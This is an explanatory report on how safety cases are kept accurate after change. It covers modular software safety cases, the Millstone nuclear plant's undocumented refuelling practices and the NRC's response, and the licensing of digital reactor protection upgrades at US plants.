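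The UK Ministry of Defence paid for a trial on the mission computer of an aircraft it was buying from BAE Systems. The team wrote a modular safety case for the software alongside the conventional one, so the project wasn't at risk if the new method failed. Fenn and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible for this type of computer, but they had tested only the first step, building the modules. The procedure for using the modules to limit the work after a change was still under development, so the trial couldn't show whether the method reduced that work.

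Modules also take more work at the start, because engineers have to predict likely changes and record the dependencies in detail. Missing a dependency is dangerous because engineers might not update a module that a change has made false. The trial team searched for dependencies by hand and considered this adequate for the level of assurance they needed, but recommended a more formal method for higher-risk systems. For small systems, modules may not save enough work to justify the extra effort.

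Years of changes can also tie a system's parts together, which makes good boundaries harder to find. At the automation company, 97 percent of the references in the impact reports belonged to a single connected network, in which different issues led to the same documents. Borg and colleagues took this as a sign that the system had become deeply intertwined, although two changes that affect the same document don't necessarily affect each other.

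The group's process later evolved to handle changes as a series of small updates instead of occasional major ones. But Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat found in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* that it lacked detailed guidance on handling the impact of a change. No before-and-after cost measurements from these trials appear to be public.

### How fixed costs add up

There also seems to be no public figure for the hours or money needed to renew the safety case of a car, an aircraft or a defence system after a software change. Companies often update safety-critical software, but no case study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the time or money spent assuring each release. The best available numbers are still one automation company's estimates, which are more than a decade old.

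A calculation with invented numbers shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a company makes 240 changes a year and spends two hours analysing each, or 480 hours in total. Each release also needs 400 hours of work that doesn't depend on how many changes it contains, such as rerunning the full set of tests, updating the safety case report and taking the assessor through it. The annual total is then 480 hours plus 400 hours for each release.

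| Releases a year | Fixed work (hours) | Impact analysis (hours) | Total (hours) | Hours per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 480 | 880 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 480 | 2,080 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 4,800 | 480 | 5,280 | 22 |
| 52 | 20,800 | 480 | 21,280 | 89 |

The company makes the same 240 changes in every row, but assuring weekly releases takes 24 times as many hours as assuring a single annual one. At 1,700 hours per person, the weekly schedule would need between 12 and 13 full-time staff, and the annual release about half of one person's time. This workload gives a company a strong reason to save up its changes and release them together, or to skip some of the fixed work.

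A tool that halved the time for impact analysis would save 240 hours a year, however often the company released. That is 27 percent of the total hours with one release a year, but only about 1 percent with 52. To release weekly in the same 880 hours a year that an annual release takes, the company would have to cut the fixed work per release from 400 hours to less than 8.

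## Millstone and the drift of US nuclear plants from their design basis

US nuclear plants avoid some of the overhead of each change because their own engineers may decide that a change is safe and make it without waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant determines whether a change needs the NRC's prior approval. Under 10 CFR 50.71(e), it periodically updates its final safety analysis report (FSAR) so that engineers can judge the next change against the plant as it is now. Engineers call the revised report the updated FSAR, or UFSAR.

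This arrangement works only if the UFSAR describes the plant correctly. It didn't at Millstone, a Connecticut site with three reactors. In most refuelling outages from 1974 to 1991, staff at Unit 1 moved fuel earlier than the UFSAR assumed, and the NRC took little action until it received a petition in 1995. The NRC then ordered the owner to have outside engineers check the reactors, which produced an unusually detailed comparison of a plant with its safety documents.

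### Which changes need approval

In the Millstone years, an engineer who wanted to make a change under 50.59 went through these steps:

1. Check whether the FSAR describes the equipment or procedure. If it doesn't, the rule does not apply.
2. Check whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence. If so, the plant must ask the NRC.
3. Write a safety evaluation of whether the change involves an "unreviewed safety question". It does if it might raise the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction that the FSAR already analyses, make a new type of accident or malfunction possible, or reduce a margin of safety behind the technical specifications.
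4. If the answer is yes, apply for a licence amendment. If it is no, make the change and keep the evaluation on file.

The same steps covered a new valve, a rewritten procedure and a digital control upgrade.

NRC rule 50.71(e) governs the content of each FSAR update. Thompson (1997), then acting head of the NRC's staff, explains in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* that an update must reflect the information and analyses that the plant has sent to the NRC, and the effects of every change to equipment or procedures described in the FSAR. It must be at least as detailed as the original FSAR.

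Engineers use the FSAR to decide whether a change needs an evaluation, so a plant with a brief FSAR has to evaluate fewer changes than a plant with a detailed one. Older plants tended to have brief FSARs. Thompson also reported that plants and the NRC had not consistently applied the update rule to new design bases, such as those developed in response to new regulations. Anything missing from the FSAR could then be missing from the next evaluation.

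As with the tank's pump, an engineer who relies on an out-of-date figure can approve a change that exceeds the plant's capacity. Under 50.59, this can happen through a series of small changes. Suppose a cooling system can remove 100 units of heat, the FSAR lists the load as 90, and engineers make three changes that each add 4 units. If nobody updates the FSAR, each change appears to raise the load to 94, but the third raises it to 102. With an up-to-date FSAR, engineers would see the problem before making the third change, but the first two would still have used 8 of the 10 units of margin without anyone at the NRC having considered the total.

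In the late 1980s, before Millstone, NRC inspectors found plants that were making modifications without a complete or accurate understanding of their own design basis. The industry drew up voluntary guidelines for collecting design information in 1990. The NRC relied on such voluntary work and put less emphasis on design-basis reviews in the early 1990s, as its staff later acknowledged in the NRC study of design-basis issues.

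### Refuelling at Unit 1

Used fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, though less as time passes. During refuelling, staff at Unit 1 moved fuel from the reactor into a storage pool, whose cooling system had to remove the heat. The longer they left the fuel in the reactor after shutdown, the less heat it added to the pool.

The UFSAR covered two cases. In the normal one, staff moved part of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's heat exchangers could handle the heat alone. In the other, which the UFSAR called "emergency" or "abnormal", staff moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the reactor's shutdown cooling system helped cool the pool.

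The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) records that in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, staff began moving the whole core before the 250 hours had passed. In seven of the ten, they began before 150 hours. In another outage they started moving part of the core too early. The owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, wrote no 50.59 evaluation for any of this. From 1980 to 1991, its staff also connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool without a written procedure.

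The pool never exceeded its temperature limit of 150°F (66°C), and the two cooling systems together could always remove the heat. But in most of these outages, the pool's own heat exchangers could not remove all the heat. The plant relied on a second system, which staff ran without a procedure, to remove a heat load nobody had checked against the design.

The early starts go back to the unit's second refuelling outage, so the UFSAR's description had hardly ever matched how staff refuelled the reactor. That makes "drift" a slightly misleading word here. The mismatch required no change to hardware, so a check of the plant's modifications would not have found it.

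The company had several chances to notice the early starts. In June 1988, it asked the NRC for permission to store more fuel in the pool, supporting the request with an analysis of the UFSAR's two cases. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether staff waited 150 or 250 hours in practice. Someone raised the issue in June 1992, and in October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that the pool might have been outside its design basis. The report described a hypothetical case in which staff began at 150 hours, but left out at least seven outages in which they had begun earlier. In April 1994, the NRC recorded a violation but took no enforcement action. It later said it would have acted more strongly if it had known the full extent of the early starts.

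### The petition and the shutdowns

In July 1995, the company applied for a licence amendment to let it routinely move the whole core. On 21 August, George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC to refuse. According to *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly broken the terms of its licence for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments through false statements.

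Unit 1 shut down for a planned refuelling on 4 November 1995 (NRC, 1998). Four days later, the NRC held a public meeting near the site. The NRC did its own assessment of the design, procedures and heat calculations before granting the amendment on 9 November. Staff finished moving the core on 19 November, closely followed by NRC inspectors (NRC, 1996). The company could therefore show that a version of the practice was acceptable once it did the analysis, which it had not done for two decades.

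On 13 December, the NRC required the company to state under oath what it had done to ensure that Unit 1 would operate in line with its licence, the regulations and the UFSAR. The company set up a team to find out why the UFSAR was inaccurate. The team warned that, given the causes it had identified, Units 2 and 3 and the company's Haddam Neck plant could have the same problem. The NRC passed the team's report on to every US plant in *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996).

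The warning was justified. In September 1996, the NRC (1996) announced that a special inspection of Units 2 and 3 had found apparent failures to control design changes and to maintain the UFSARs. All three units stayed shut for about two years or longer. Unit 3 restarted on 30 June 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but the company decided to close Unit 1 permanently for economic reasons.

### The penalty

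In December 1997, the NRC proposed a $2.1 million penalty for violations at the three units. The largest part, $1 million, was for failing to correct problems, many of which the company's own staff had already identified. Inadequate engineering and violations of the technical specifications accounted for $500,000 each, and quality assurance failures for the remaining $100,000. The engineering violations included making design changes without adequate safety evaluations and not updating the UFSAR after modifications, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997).

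In one of these violations, the pipes that return water to Unit 1's pool lacked the half-inch holes that the design called for. Such holes let in air so that a broken pipe can't siphon the pool empty. When the company rearranged the fuel racks in 1978 and 1988, the work instructions omitted the holes. Staff ran the cooling system without them until the company noticed in August 1995.

In May 1999 the NRC cited the early refuelling, which the $2.1 million penalty had not covered. It attributed the refuelling to "careless disregard" of its requirements but imposed no further penalty. Most of the violations were more than five years old and so beyond the statute of limitations. The NRC also reasoned that the company had already paid a penalty for the same underlying problems, kept the units shut for two years and replaced most of its management.

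The NRC also decided that moving the whole core at every refuelling was not a violation, even though the UFSAR called it "abnormal". The NRC could not establish that this word committed the company to do so only rarely, and it encouraged plants to empty the core because this reduces some risks during shutdown. The only violation was in the timing, for which the UFSAR gave specific numbers that the NRC could enforce.

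### Why the NRC missed it

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency, examined why NRC staff had not acted. The NRC (1995) summarised the findings in a letter from its chairman, Shirley Jackson, to Senator Joseph Lieberman. Staff in the regional office knew that Unit 1 routinely moved its whole core, but did not know that this differed from the normal case in the FSAR. Staff at headquarters had opportunities to evaluate the practice but didn't take them. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to hide anything. The NRC lists the final report, dated 21 December 1995, under the title *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate - Millstone Unit 1*.

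The NRC therefore had the document and knew at least part of what the company did in practice, but nobody compared the two. In June 1988, eight days before it requested more storage, the company told NRC staff at a meeting that it moved the whole core. That disclosure was not enough to reveal the violation, which concerned how many hours the fuel had waited, so someone would have had to compare the refuelling log with the UFSAR to find it.

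Thompson gave a broader explanation. Some NRC staff and some plants did not clearly understand what the licensing basis and the design basis were. Both had trouble finding the documents, which were spread over decades of correspondence, and did not always use them when inspecting or changing a plant. The NRC had also approved changes based on information in documents that companies could later alter without regulatory control.

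The company's own investigation found that its administrative process would not have kept the FSAR accurate even if staff had followed it exactly. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the process could have found nothing wrong.

NRC staff surveyed refuelling at all US reactors and found that only a few might have refuelled in ways that did not match their FSARs. Most of the other discrepancies that inspectors found were of low significance. Thompson therefore warned that checking documents more thoroughly could divert inspectors from problems that affect safety more. The concern is reasonable, but the special inspections at the company's own plants did find significant problems.

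### What outside engineers found at Units 3 and 2

On 14 August 1996, the NRC ordered the company to have independent contractors verify its corrections before each unit restarted. At Unit 3, the company first reviewed the design and licensing bases of all 88 of the more safety-significant systems and fixed what it found. Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that the company had chosen and the NRC had approved, then looked for what remained. Its work had three parts, which Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, described to the NRC's commissioners:

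- an in-depth review of 15 of the 88 systems, including their connections with 51 others;
- a check of the critical design characteristics of the 22 systems that limit the consequences of the accidents the FSAR analyses;
- a review of 11 processes through which staff could change the plant without using the main design-change process, such as altering a procedure, a drawing or an instrument setting. This part included about 300 past changes from the whole time the unit had held a licence.

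The engineers graded each discrepancy from 1 to 4. Level 1 meant that a safety system could not do its job, and Level 2 meant that one of the duplicate sets of equipment within a system could not. At Level 3, the plant departed from its design or licensing basis, but the system would still have worked. Level 4 covered minor errors in calculations, documents or drawings that left the plant within both bases.

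Another firm, Parsons Power Group, later did the same kind of review at Unit 2. The table combines Callan's figures with those in Travers (1999), *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2*, which also gives the final Level 3 count for Unit 3.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the company's own review | 88 | 63 |
| Systems the contractor reviewed in depth | 15 | 11 |
| Accident-mitigation systems checked | 22 | 56 |
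| Change processes reviewed | 11 | 14 |
| Past changes examined | about 300 | about 460 |
| Contractor's engineering hours | 160,000 | 223,500 |
| Level 1 and 2 discrepancies | 0 | 0 |
| Level 3 discrepancies | 22 | 75 |
| Level 4 discrepancies | 580 (by 21 May 1998) | 521 |

At 1,700 hours per person per year, the Unit 3 review took about 94 person-years. It produced strong evidence that the company's clean-up had left no serious mismatch in the systems the contractor examined. The zeros in the table don't show the plant's condition before the clean-up. A better indication is the 26 event reports involving design-basis issues filed for Unit 3 in 1997, five times the industry average.

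The contractor examined only 15 of the 88 systems in depth, and Callan accepted that similar discrepancies probably remained in the others, though he expected them to be minor too. A Connecticut state advisory council chose two groups that covered 11 of the 15 systems, and the NRC chose the rest, so the sample was not random and the counts should not be scaled up to all 88. The totals also combine all parts of the review, so they don't give an error rate for the 300 past changes.

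The NRC also found problems during its own checks at Unit 3, which took about 12,000 inspection hours. Its inspectors raised the possibility that trapped air could disable the pumps that inject water into the reactor. The company eventually satisfied the NRC that the air would not stop the pumps from working, but only after extending its review to about 25 systems that would respond to a small leak of reactor coolant.

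Unit 2 had more than three times as many Level 3 discrepancies, but it wasn't necessarily in a worse state. It was older, and its licensing basis was less clearly defined. Where the requirement was unclear, Parsons generally took the stricter reading, which typically produced a Level 3 finding. About 20 of the 75 were in problem areas that the company had already identified and was still searching. Travers nevertheless reported a more general fault in the company's process, which did not ensure that the figures in its accident analyses matched the plant as built and the procedures its operators followed.

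### The rest of the fleet

In October 1996, the NRC wrote to every US nuclear plant to ask how it kept its operations within its design basis, how well this worked, and what it had done to document the design basis. Most plants had started a programme to collect design documents, though the programmes varied widely in scope and depth. In July 1997, NRC staff concluded that the industry as a whole needed no further action, and they followed up at particular plants. The staff had asked about processes, which Millstone had also had, so they could not tell from the replies how many mismatches with the design basis existed.

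The closest thing to a count comes from a study of event reports, which found 563 reports of design-basis issues in 1997 and classified 22 percent of those it screened as potentially significant for risk. According to the NRC, US plants filed more than 3,100 such reports from 1985 to 1997, or about 240 a year. Six reactors filed 28 percent of the 1997 reports, including 37 from Crystal River 3.

Plants licensed from 1964 to 1974 averaged 6.1 reports each in 1997, against 3.6 for those licensed from 1985 onwards. Fifty-seven percent of the older plants had at least one potentially significant issue, compared with 19 percent of the newer ones. NRC staff thought the main reason was that the older plants' design records were poorer and harder to find. Older plants have also had more years in which to make changes, so these figures can't separate the effect of drift from that of poor original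 records.

The 22 percent is probably too high, because staff sorted the issues at every plant with the same generic list, which included equipment important at only some plants. In an earlier version of the study, NRC staff expected a closer look at each plant to clear some of the issues. The share that met the NRC's threshold for a possible precursor to a core-damage accident was much smaller, and it fell from 8.3 percent in 1991 to about 0.5 percent in 1997 as the number of reports rose. One explanation is that plants searched harder and most of the additional problems they reported were minor.

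The NRC's own ratings may have discouraged managers from making such searches. The NRC study found that plants that had thorough design inspections often reported more issues and then received lower ratings for engineering, which in some cases led to closer oversight.

### What the NRC changed

After Millstone, the NRC told inspectors to read the relevant parts of the FSAR before each inspection and check that the plant had put its commitments into practice. It also revised its enforcement policy on departures from the FSAR. It set aside $4.5 million a year in 1997 and 1998 for teams of NRC staff and outside design engineers to carry out 12 design inspections annually.

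Thompson also made a more ambitious proposal, to require each plant to compile its whole licensing basis in the FSAR or a similar document. This would have directly addressed the problem of scattered records. But NRC rules allow most new requirements for existing plants only if they substantially increase protection, and the staff doubted that most of their long-term proposals, including this one, would pass that test.

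The NRC rewrote 50.59 in 1999, after its staff and the plants had disagreed about which changes the rule covered and when a change needed approval. Read literally, the old test required NRC review of any change that might make an accident even slightly more likely. The NRC dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" and adopted eight criteria that let plants make changes without approval if they increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident no more than minimally. This spares the NRC from reviewing trivial changes, but it also makes an accurate FSAR more important, because minimal increases can add up, as in the cooling example, and only an updated FSAR will show the total.

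In 2000, the NRC also stopped requiring plants to report a condition simply because it was outside the design basis, so counts from later years are not comparable with the 563.

### Changing the document instead of the plant

Fifteen years after the new 50.59 criteria, Millstone again faced questions about its compliance with the rule. The NRC was concerned that Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, which now owned the site, had altered Unit 2's UFSAR without the required approval.

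One change, as at Unit 1, concerned how soon staff could move used fuel. In 2010, Dominion cut the required wait from 150 hours to 100. The other change concerned an accident in which relief valves open by mistake and let coolant escape from the reactor. The UFSAR had relied on water from the charging pumps to help control this accident, and Dominion removed the pumps from the analysis. The NRC also believed Dominion had given it incomplete and inaccurate information about the pumps.

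The NRC and Dominion settled these apparent violations through mediation in July 2015 without agreeing on whether any had been wilful. Under the resulting order, Dominion returned to its earlier requirements and applied for licence amendments. The NRC approved both changes in late 2016, according to its *Confirmation of Completion of Actions Taken by Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, Inc* (2017). For the fuel, it accepted the 100 hours together with an average rate of six fuel assemblies an hour.

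An inspector could have found the problem at Unit 1 by comparing the UFSAR with what staff did. At Unit 2, that comparison might have revealed nothing wrong, because Dominion had changed the UFSAR itself. The inspector would also have needed the version the NRC had last approved, since a safety case can be up to date without anyone outside the company having accepted it.

Dominion investigated the change to the waiting time and found too little rigour and challenge, even though the 50.59 screening process had prompted staff to think about approval. A wider review of its 50.59 problems since 2012 found that managers had paid attention to the process only intermittently. They improved after NRC inspectors found problems, then let the improvement lapse.

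The order also required outside reviewers to check a random sample of Dominion's 50.59 decisions from 2002 to 2015. They examined 320 decisions on whether the rule applied, 203 screenings of whether a change needed a full evaluation, and 16 full evaluations. The NRC letter does not give the number of wrong decisions, which would have provided a rare estimate of how often a plant misjudges its need for approval. It records only that Dominion took corrective action on the issues the reviewers identified, and that NRC inspectors rechecked four of the full evaluations and found nothing significant.

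## The cost of licensing digital control upgrades at US nuclear plants

At Millstone, an engineer could check the UFSAR by comparing a number of hours with the refuelling log, but software allows few checks that simple. When a US plant wants to install computers in place of the ageing electronics used to shut down its reactor, its engineers usually can't approve the change themselves under 50.59, so the owner has to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment. The NRC took two years to approve the application for Oconee in South Carolina, more than three for Limerick in Pennsylvania and more than five for Diablo Canyon in California.

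### One fault in every channel

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as pressure and water level and shuts the reactor down if they pass a limit. It has several channels that do the same job separately and then vote, so that one broken part can't disable the system.

Suppose a system has four channels and shuts down the reactor when any two of them signal for a shutdown. Each channel fails in one of every 1,000 demands, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three channels fail together, which happens in about four of every billion demands. If the owner installs computers that all run the same program, and a fault in the program stops every channel in one of every 100,000 demands, the system fails about 2,500 times as often. Adding a fifth channel with the same program wouldn't help.

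Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Analogue equipment can have one too, for instance when a technician miscalibrates every channel the same way. But copies of a program are identical, so a design fault in one is in all of them. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues describe common-cause software failure as a remaining obstacle to qualifying digital equipment for nuclear plants. They note that existing analyses of common-cause failure mainly covered hardware.

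The usual defence is diversity, or giving the same job to different kinds of equipment. Diablo Canyon's new design split the work between a microprocessor-based controller and a system built from programmable logic chips, according to the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016). *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) explains that the project's scope included a separate "diverse protection system" that runs on a different control platform. Diversity strengthens the safety argument, but engineers must also keep that argument up to date with changes to the second system.

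Test results are also weaker evidence for software than for simple analogue circuits. If a simple analogue circuit trips correctly at two pressures, engineers can reasonably expect it to trip at the pressures in between. But a program may handle one particular value or sequence of events differently, and testers can't try them all. When a programmer edits the code, the old test results count as evidence for the new version only if someone shows that the edit did not change the tested behaviour.

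NRC staff reported in *Licensing Modifications to Digital Safety Systems* (2017) that test results often prompt significant design changes, which may invalidate safety conclusions that reviewers have already reached.

### When a plant may decide for itself

Software makes two of the 50.59 questions hard to answer: whether a change makes a malfunction more than minimally more likely, and whether it could cause a malfunction with a different result from those in the UFSAR. A UFSAR covers single failures, such as the loss of one channel, but a software fault could disable all the channels at once. Engineers may weigh the benefits of the new equipment against this risk only if the good and bad effects depend on each other.

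In May 2018, the NRC (2018) explained how a plant could answer these questions for lower-risk equipment. The explanation supplemented RIS 2002-22, a 2002 notice that endorsed the industry's guidance on digital upgrades. Engineers may write a "qualitative assessment" of how likely the equipment is to fail, based on its design, the quality of the process that produced it, and its service record. If they conclude that the likelihood is "sufficiently low", their 50.59 evaluation doesn't have to consider the effects of that failure.

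The likelihood of a failure is "sufficiently low" if it is much lower than that of the single failures in the UFSAR and about the same as that of common-cause failures the UFSAR leaves out, such as maintenance errors. There is no numerical threshold. Engineers may also offset weakness in one area with strength in another. Suppose a plant wants to fit the same new digital controller to two backup cooling fans. The controller has little operating history, but it is so simple that its maker has tested nearly everything it can do. The engineers could cite this testing to make up for the short history and, if the rest of the assessment was sound, install the controllers without asking the NRC for approval.

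Plant operators couldn't rely on this supplement alone to computerise a reactor's shutdown logic. The NRC wrote that the supplement was not meant for replacements of the reactor protection system or of the system that starts emergency cooling and other safety equipment, because such replacements would probably raise further issues.

Plants had already been making digital changes under 50.59, so the supplement explained how to justify them and gave no new permission. NRC inspectors had found inconsistent engineering evaluations and poorly documented answers to the 50.59 questions. The guidance took more than three years and over 50 public meetings, according to *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. In *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*, the NRC later endorsed, with additions,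 NEI's more detailed May 2020 guidance on digital changes.

The qualitative assessment saves work at first but has to be kept current. Its conclusion depends on the controller's design and service history, and a software update can change the design and make part of the service history inapplicable. An engineer who installs an update therefore has to check whether the assessment still holds, even though the UFSAR may never mention the failure that the assessment ruled out.

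### The licence amendment and ISG-06

To change a protection system, the owner submits a licence amendment request that describes the proposed change and identifies the parts of the licensing basis it affects. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, ask the owner questions, audit the work and write a safety evaluation. Since 2011 they have followed interim guidance called ISG-06.

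Under the original ISG-06, NRC staff followed a project almost to the end. They reviewed the plans, then audited the procedures and the work in progress, and finally read the test reports. The guidance showed an 18-month timetable from application to approval. The NRC could not decide until the vendor had built the system and tested it in the factory, so an owner might spend much of the project's budget before learning whether it could use the system.

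The guidance was meant to scale the review to how much of the system was new. Vendors build protection systems on a general-purpose "platform" of hardware and software, which the NRC can approve separately. A Tier 1 application used an approved platform unchanged, Tier 2 used one with deviations, and Tier 3 used a new one. The idea resembles the UK avionics companies' modular safety cases.

Staff concluded in 2017 that the tiers hadn't predicted the effort well. The work also depended on how complex the system was, what backup equipment the plant already had, and whether the change altered the plant's operating limits. These factors all concern how a platform fits into a particular plant, so approving the platform can't settle them. This suggests that much of the cost of a modular safety case may lie in the connections between modules.

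Companies asked the NRC to decide on upgrades before factory testing. In 2017, NRC staff explained that they had not agreed because a safety evaluation could not contain conditions, test results often led to design changes, and a conclusion that the system was safe would be harder to justify without those results. Within two years, the NRC had found a way to do most of what the companies wanted. The second revision of its guidance, *Licensing Process* (2018), kept a streamlined version of the tiers and added an "alternate review process".

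| | Tiered review | Alternate review |
|---|---|---|
| When the NRC decides | After factory testing | After the system design, before the vendor has built and tested the system |
| Platform | Approved, modified or new | Must be one the NRC has approved |
| Documents | Two batches, the second during the review | One complete application |
| Detailed software design and test results | NRC staff review them before deciding | The owner checks them after approval, and the NRC may inspect |
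| Control of the vendor | NRC staff evaluate the vendor's output | The owner follows a vendor oversight plan and makes commitments to the NRC |

The alternate process dropped the second batch of documents but still requires the tests, which now come later. The NRC can make an owner's promise to complete a test a condition of the licence. Its staff may also list points for later inspection, but they can't base approval on those inspections.

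The objection about testing still applies. If tests lead to a design change after approval, the owner must review the change under 10 CFR 50.59 or apply for another amendment. The safety evaluation covers an unfinished system, so someone must make sure its conclusions still hold for the installed one. The alternate process lowers the owner's financial risk by relying more on this later check.

### Four projects compared

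The table compares four applications to replace large parts of a protection system. The dates for Diablo Canyon come from the NRC's approval letter, and those for Limerick come from the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026). A federal notice by the NRC (2009) gives Oconee's application date. The information on Turkey Point in Florida comes from Florida Power & Light's *Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2024).

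| Plant | Application | Decision | Time | Supplements to the application | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | 31 January 2008 | Approval, January 2010 | 2 years | 16 | None found |
| Diablo Canyon | 26 October 2011 | Approval, 21 December 2016 | 5 years 2 months | 21 | None found; NRC waived its fees |
| Turkey Point | 30 July 2022 | Withdrawal by the owner, 19 June 2024 | 1 year 11 months | 1 | None found |
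| Limerick | 26 September 2022 | Approval, 2 January 2026 | 3 years 3 months | 30 | $167 million for the whole project |

The table leaves out Wolf Creek in Kansas and Waterford in Louisiana, whose owners also sought approval for digital safety systems but replaced less equipment. The table therefore shows little about the cost of a small change.

The only cost figure is the owner's, for Limerick (Constellation, 2026). It covers the entire modernisation and doesn't show how much was spent on licensing. The approval letters for Diablo Canyon and Limerick don't give the hours that NRC staff or the owners spent. The NRC waived its fees for Diablo Canyon because the plant was the pilot for ISG-06, so its bill would not have shown what a later applicant would pay.

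The remaining measures of cost are time and paperwork. Oconee's application involved 142 document submissions, two rounds of formal questions and four audits, two of them at the vendor's test site in Germany, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The two years don't include preparation. Duke Energy, the owner, had discussed the application's format and content with the NRC six times since May 2006, NRC records show. The whole licensing process took more than five years, according to a report by the Taiwanese utility Taipower. Duke had finished the upgrade at Unit 1 by 2011, when Nuclear News reported plans to upgrade the other two units in 2012 and 2013.

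The number of supplements is a rough measure, because a supplement can be a short answer or a complete new application. One of Limerick's 30 replaced the entire original request because Constellation had mistakenly put confidential material in the public parts. The technical content was the same apart from exceptions the company listed.

The NRC's review of Diablo Canyon's new digital protection system took more than three times as long as the 18 months given in the guidance being tested. The old system was already digital, so switching to digital once does not exempt a plant from later reviews. The application began with a 410-page evaluation. Almost five years later, the owner submitted a 209-page analysis of how the new system could fail, which is listed in the NRC's *Diablo Canyon, Units 1 and 2, Submittal of Documents* (2016).

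Limerick was meant to show that the alternate process worked for a reactor protection system. Its review was shorter than Diablo Canyon's but longer than Oconee's, though the projects differ too much for this comparison to be a fair test of the guidance. At Limerick, one digital system replaces several analogue ones, and the amendment replaced or removed more than 100 pages of operating limits for Unit 1 alone. The amendment also changed the safety classification of another system and allowed some operator actions to be automated.

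The alternate process defers some evidence until after approval, as it did at Limerick. When the NRC approved the change, Constellation still had to complete tests and analyses of whether critical components could withstand earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference. A licence condition requires it to finish these before each reactor restarts from the refuelling outage in which workers install the system. The change was still affecting the licence in July 2026, when Constellation applied for another amendment to reinstate rules that set repair deadlines according to risk (*License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications*, 2026).

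### Did licensing keep old equipment in place?

The industry complains that owners kept obsolete equipment because replacing it was too hard to license. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) says companies were still reluctant to upgrade after the 2018 guidance because of the "perceived regulatory and financial risks" of being the first to use the alternate process on a reactor protection system. The laboratory wrote the report to support the government-backed Limerick project, so it was not a neutral observer. The report also describes what companies feared, which may differ from what the process would have cost them.

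When the NRC announced the Limerick approval in January 2026, it acknowledged that much of the US fleet still relied on analogue controls, but added that operators had used existing rules to make targeted digital upgrades. Years earlier, an NRC spokesman had told POWER, for its *Note on the Oconee Top Plant*, that many plants had at least partly upgraded their controls. The delay was therefore greatest for complete protection systems, where the consequences of a common-cause failure are worst and the 2018 supplement gives the least help.

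The NRC's records support a different explanation for slow reviews, that applications arrived incomplete or before the design had settled. In September 2022, NRC staff held a public meeting on problems with Turkey Point's application and asked for more information before they would accept it. They accepted it the next month, so this caused little delay. At Limerick, the NRC found problems with the confidentiality markings in Constellation's analysis of common-cause failure. While revising the analysis, the company also recognised that a water-level trip outside the new protection system used its own programmable controller, according to NRC records. Diablo Canyon's late failure analysis also fits this explanation, but it doesn't prove the application was poor, because ISG-06 allowed owners to submit some documents as the design progressed.

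NRC staff concluded in a 2017 paper that their own licensing guidance, ISG-06, had failed to give companies the certainty they wanted. The guidance repeated requirements from other documents, and its template for the final evaluation had sections for 12 kinds of plan, although staff didn't evaluate all 12 in practice.

The two explanations are compatible. If the NRC needs a finished design before it can decide, and an owner doesn't want to pay for one until the NRC decides, the owner will apply with an unfinished design. The NRC will then ask more questions, and the long review will discourage the next owner. The alternate process addresses this problem, which suggests the NRC accepted at least part of the complaint.

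Turkey Point is weak evidence for either side. In *Request Temporary Suspension of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274* (2023), Florida Power & Light asked the NRC to pause its review because "unforeseen material supply issues" had forced the company to reduce the project's scope. The company planned to resubmit the request in December 2023 but withdrew it in June 2024, writing only that it had decided not to proceed "at this time".

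Digital changes may once have been easier to license, judging by an earlier application for the same plant. In September 1990, the company asked to use digital electronics in Turkey Point's reactor protection system, and the NRC approved this after three supplementary letters. The NRC adopted its policy on common-cause failure in digital systems later, in 1993, and its staff proposed an update in August 2022, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*. But the 1990 change was narrower than the one in 2022, so the number of letters can't show how much of the extra work came from the policy.

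To test the industry's claim properly, we would need a list of upgrades that owners considered and rejected, with their reasons. No such list appears to be public. Owners also have to consider the price of the equipment, the length of the outage and how many years the plant has left. Licensing probably delayed some protection upgrades, especially for companies that would have gone first, but we can't tell from these records how many.

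### Accurate documents for ageing equipment

An owner that keeps its old protection system avoids the licensing process, and its safety case stays current because the system described in the UFSAR has not been improved. Such a plant could have fewer mismatches between plant and document than one that had modernised.

The missed improvements can matter. Taipower reported that its ageing control systems had worn components and that spare parts were scarce. The NRC's 2018 supplement notes that digital equipment can continuously report on its own condition, which helps operators find faults. US plants are also running longer than their designers planned. Nearly all their owners have extended their licences to 60 years, according to NEI, and some are seeking 80.

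In the earlier example, wear can make the analogue system less reliable than the digital one. If the four analogue channels wear until each fails in one of every 100 demands, the system fails in about four of every million, which is still less often than the digital system with its shared fault. If each channel fails in one of every 50 demands, the system fails in about three of every 100,000, or three times as often as the digital one. Any claim based on the original failure rate is then false, even though the description of the circuits is still accurate.

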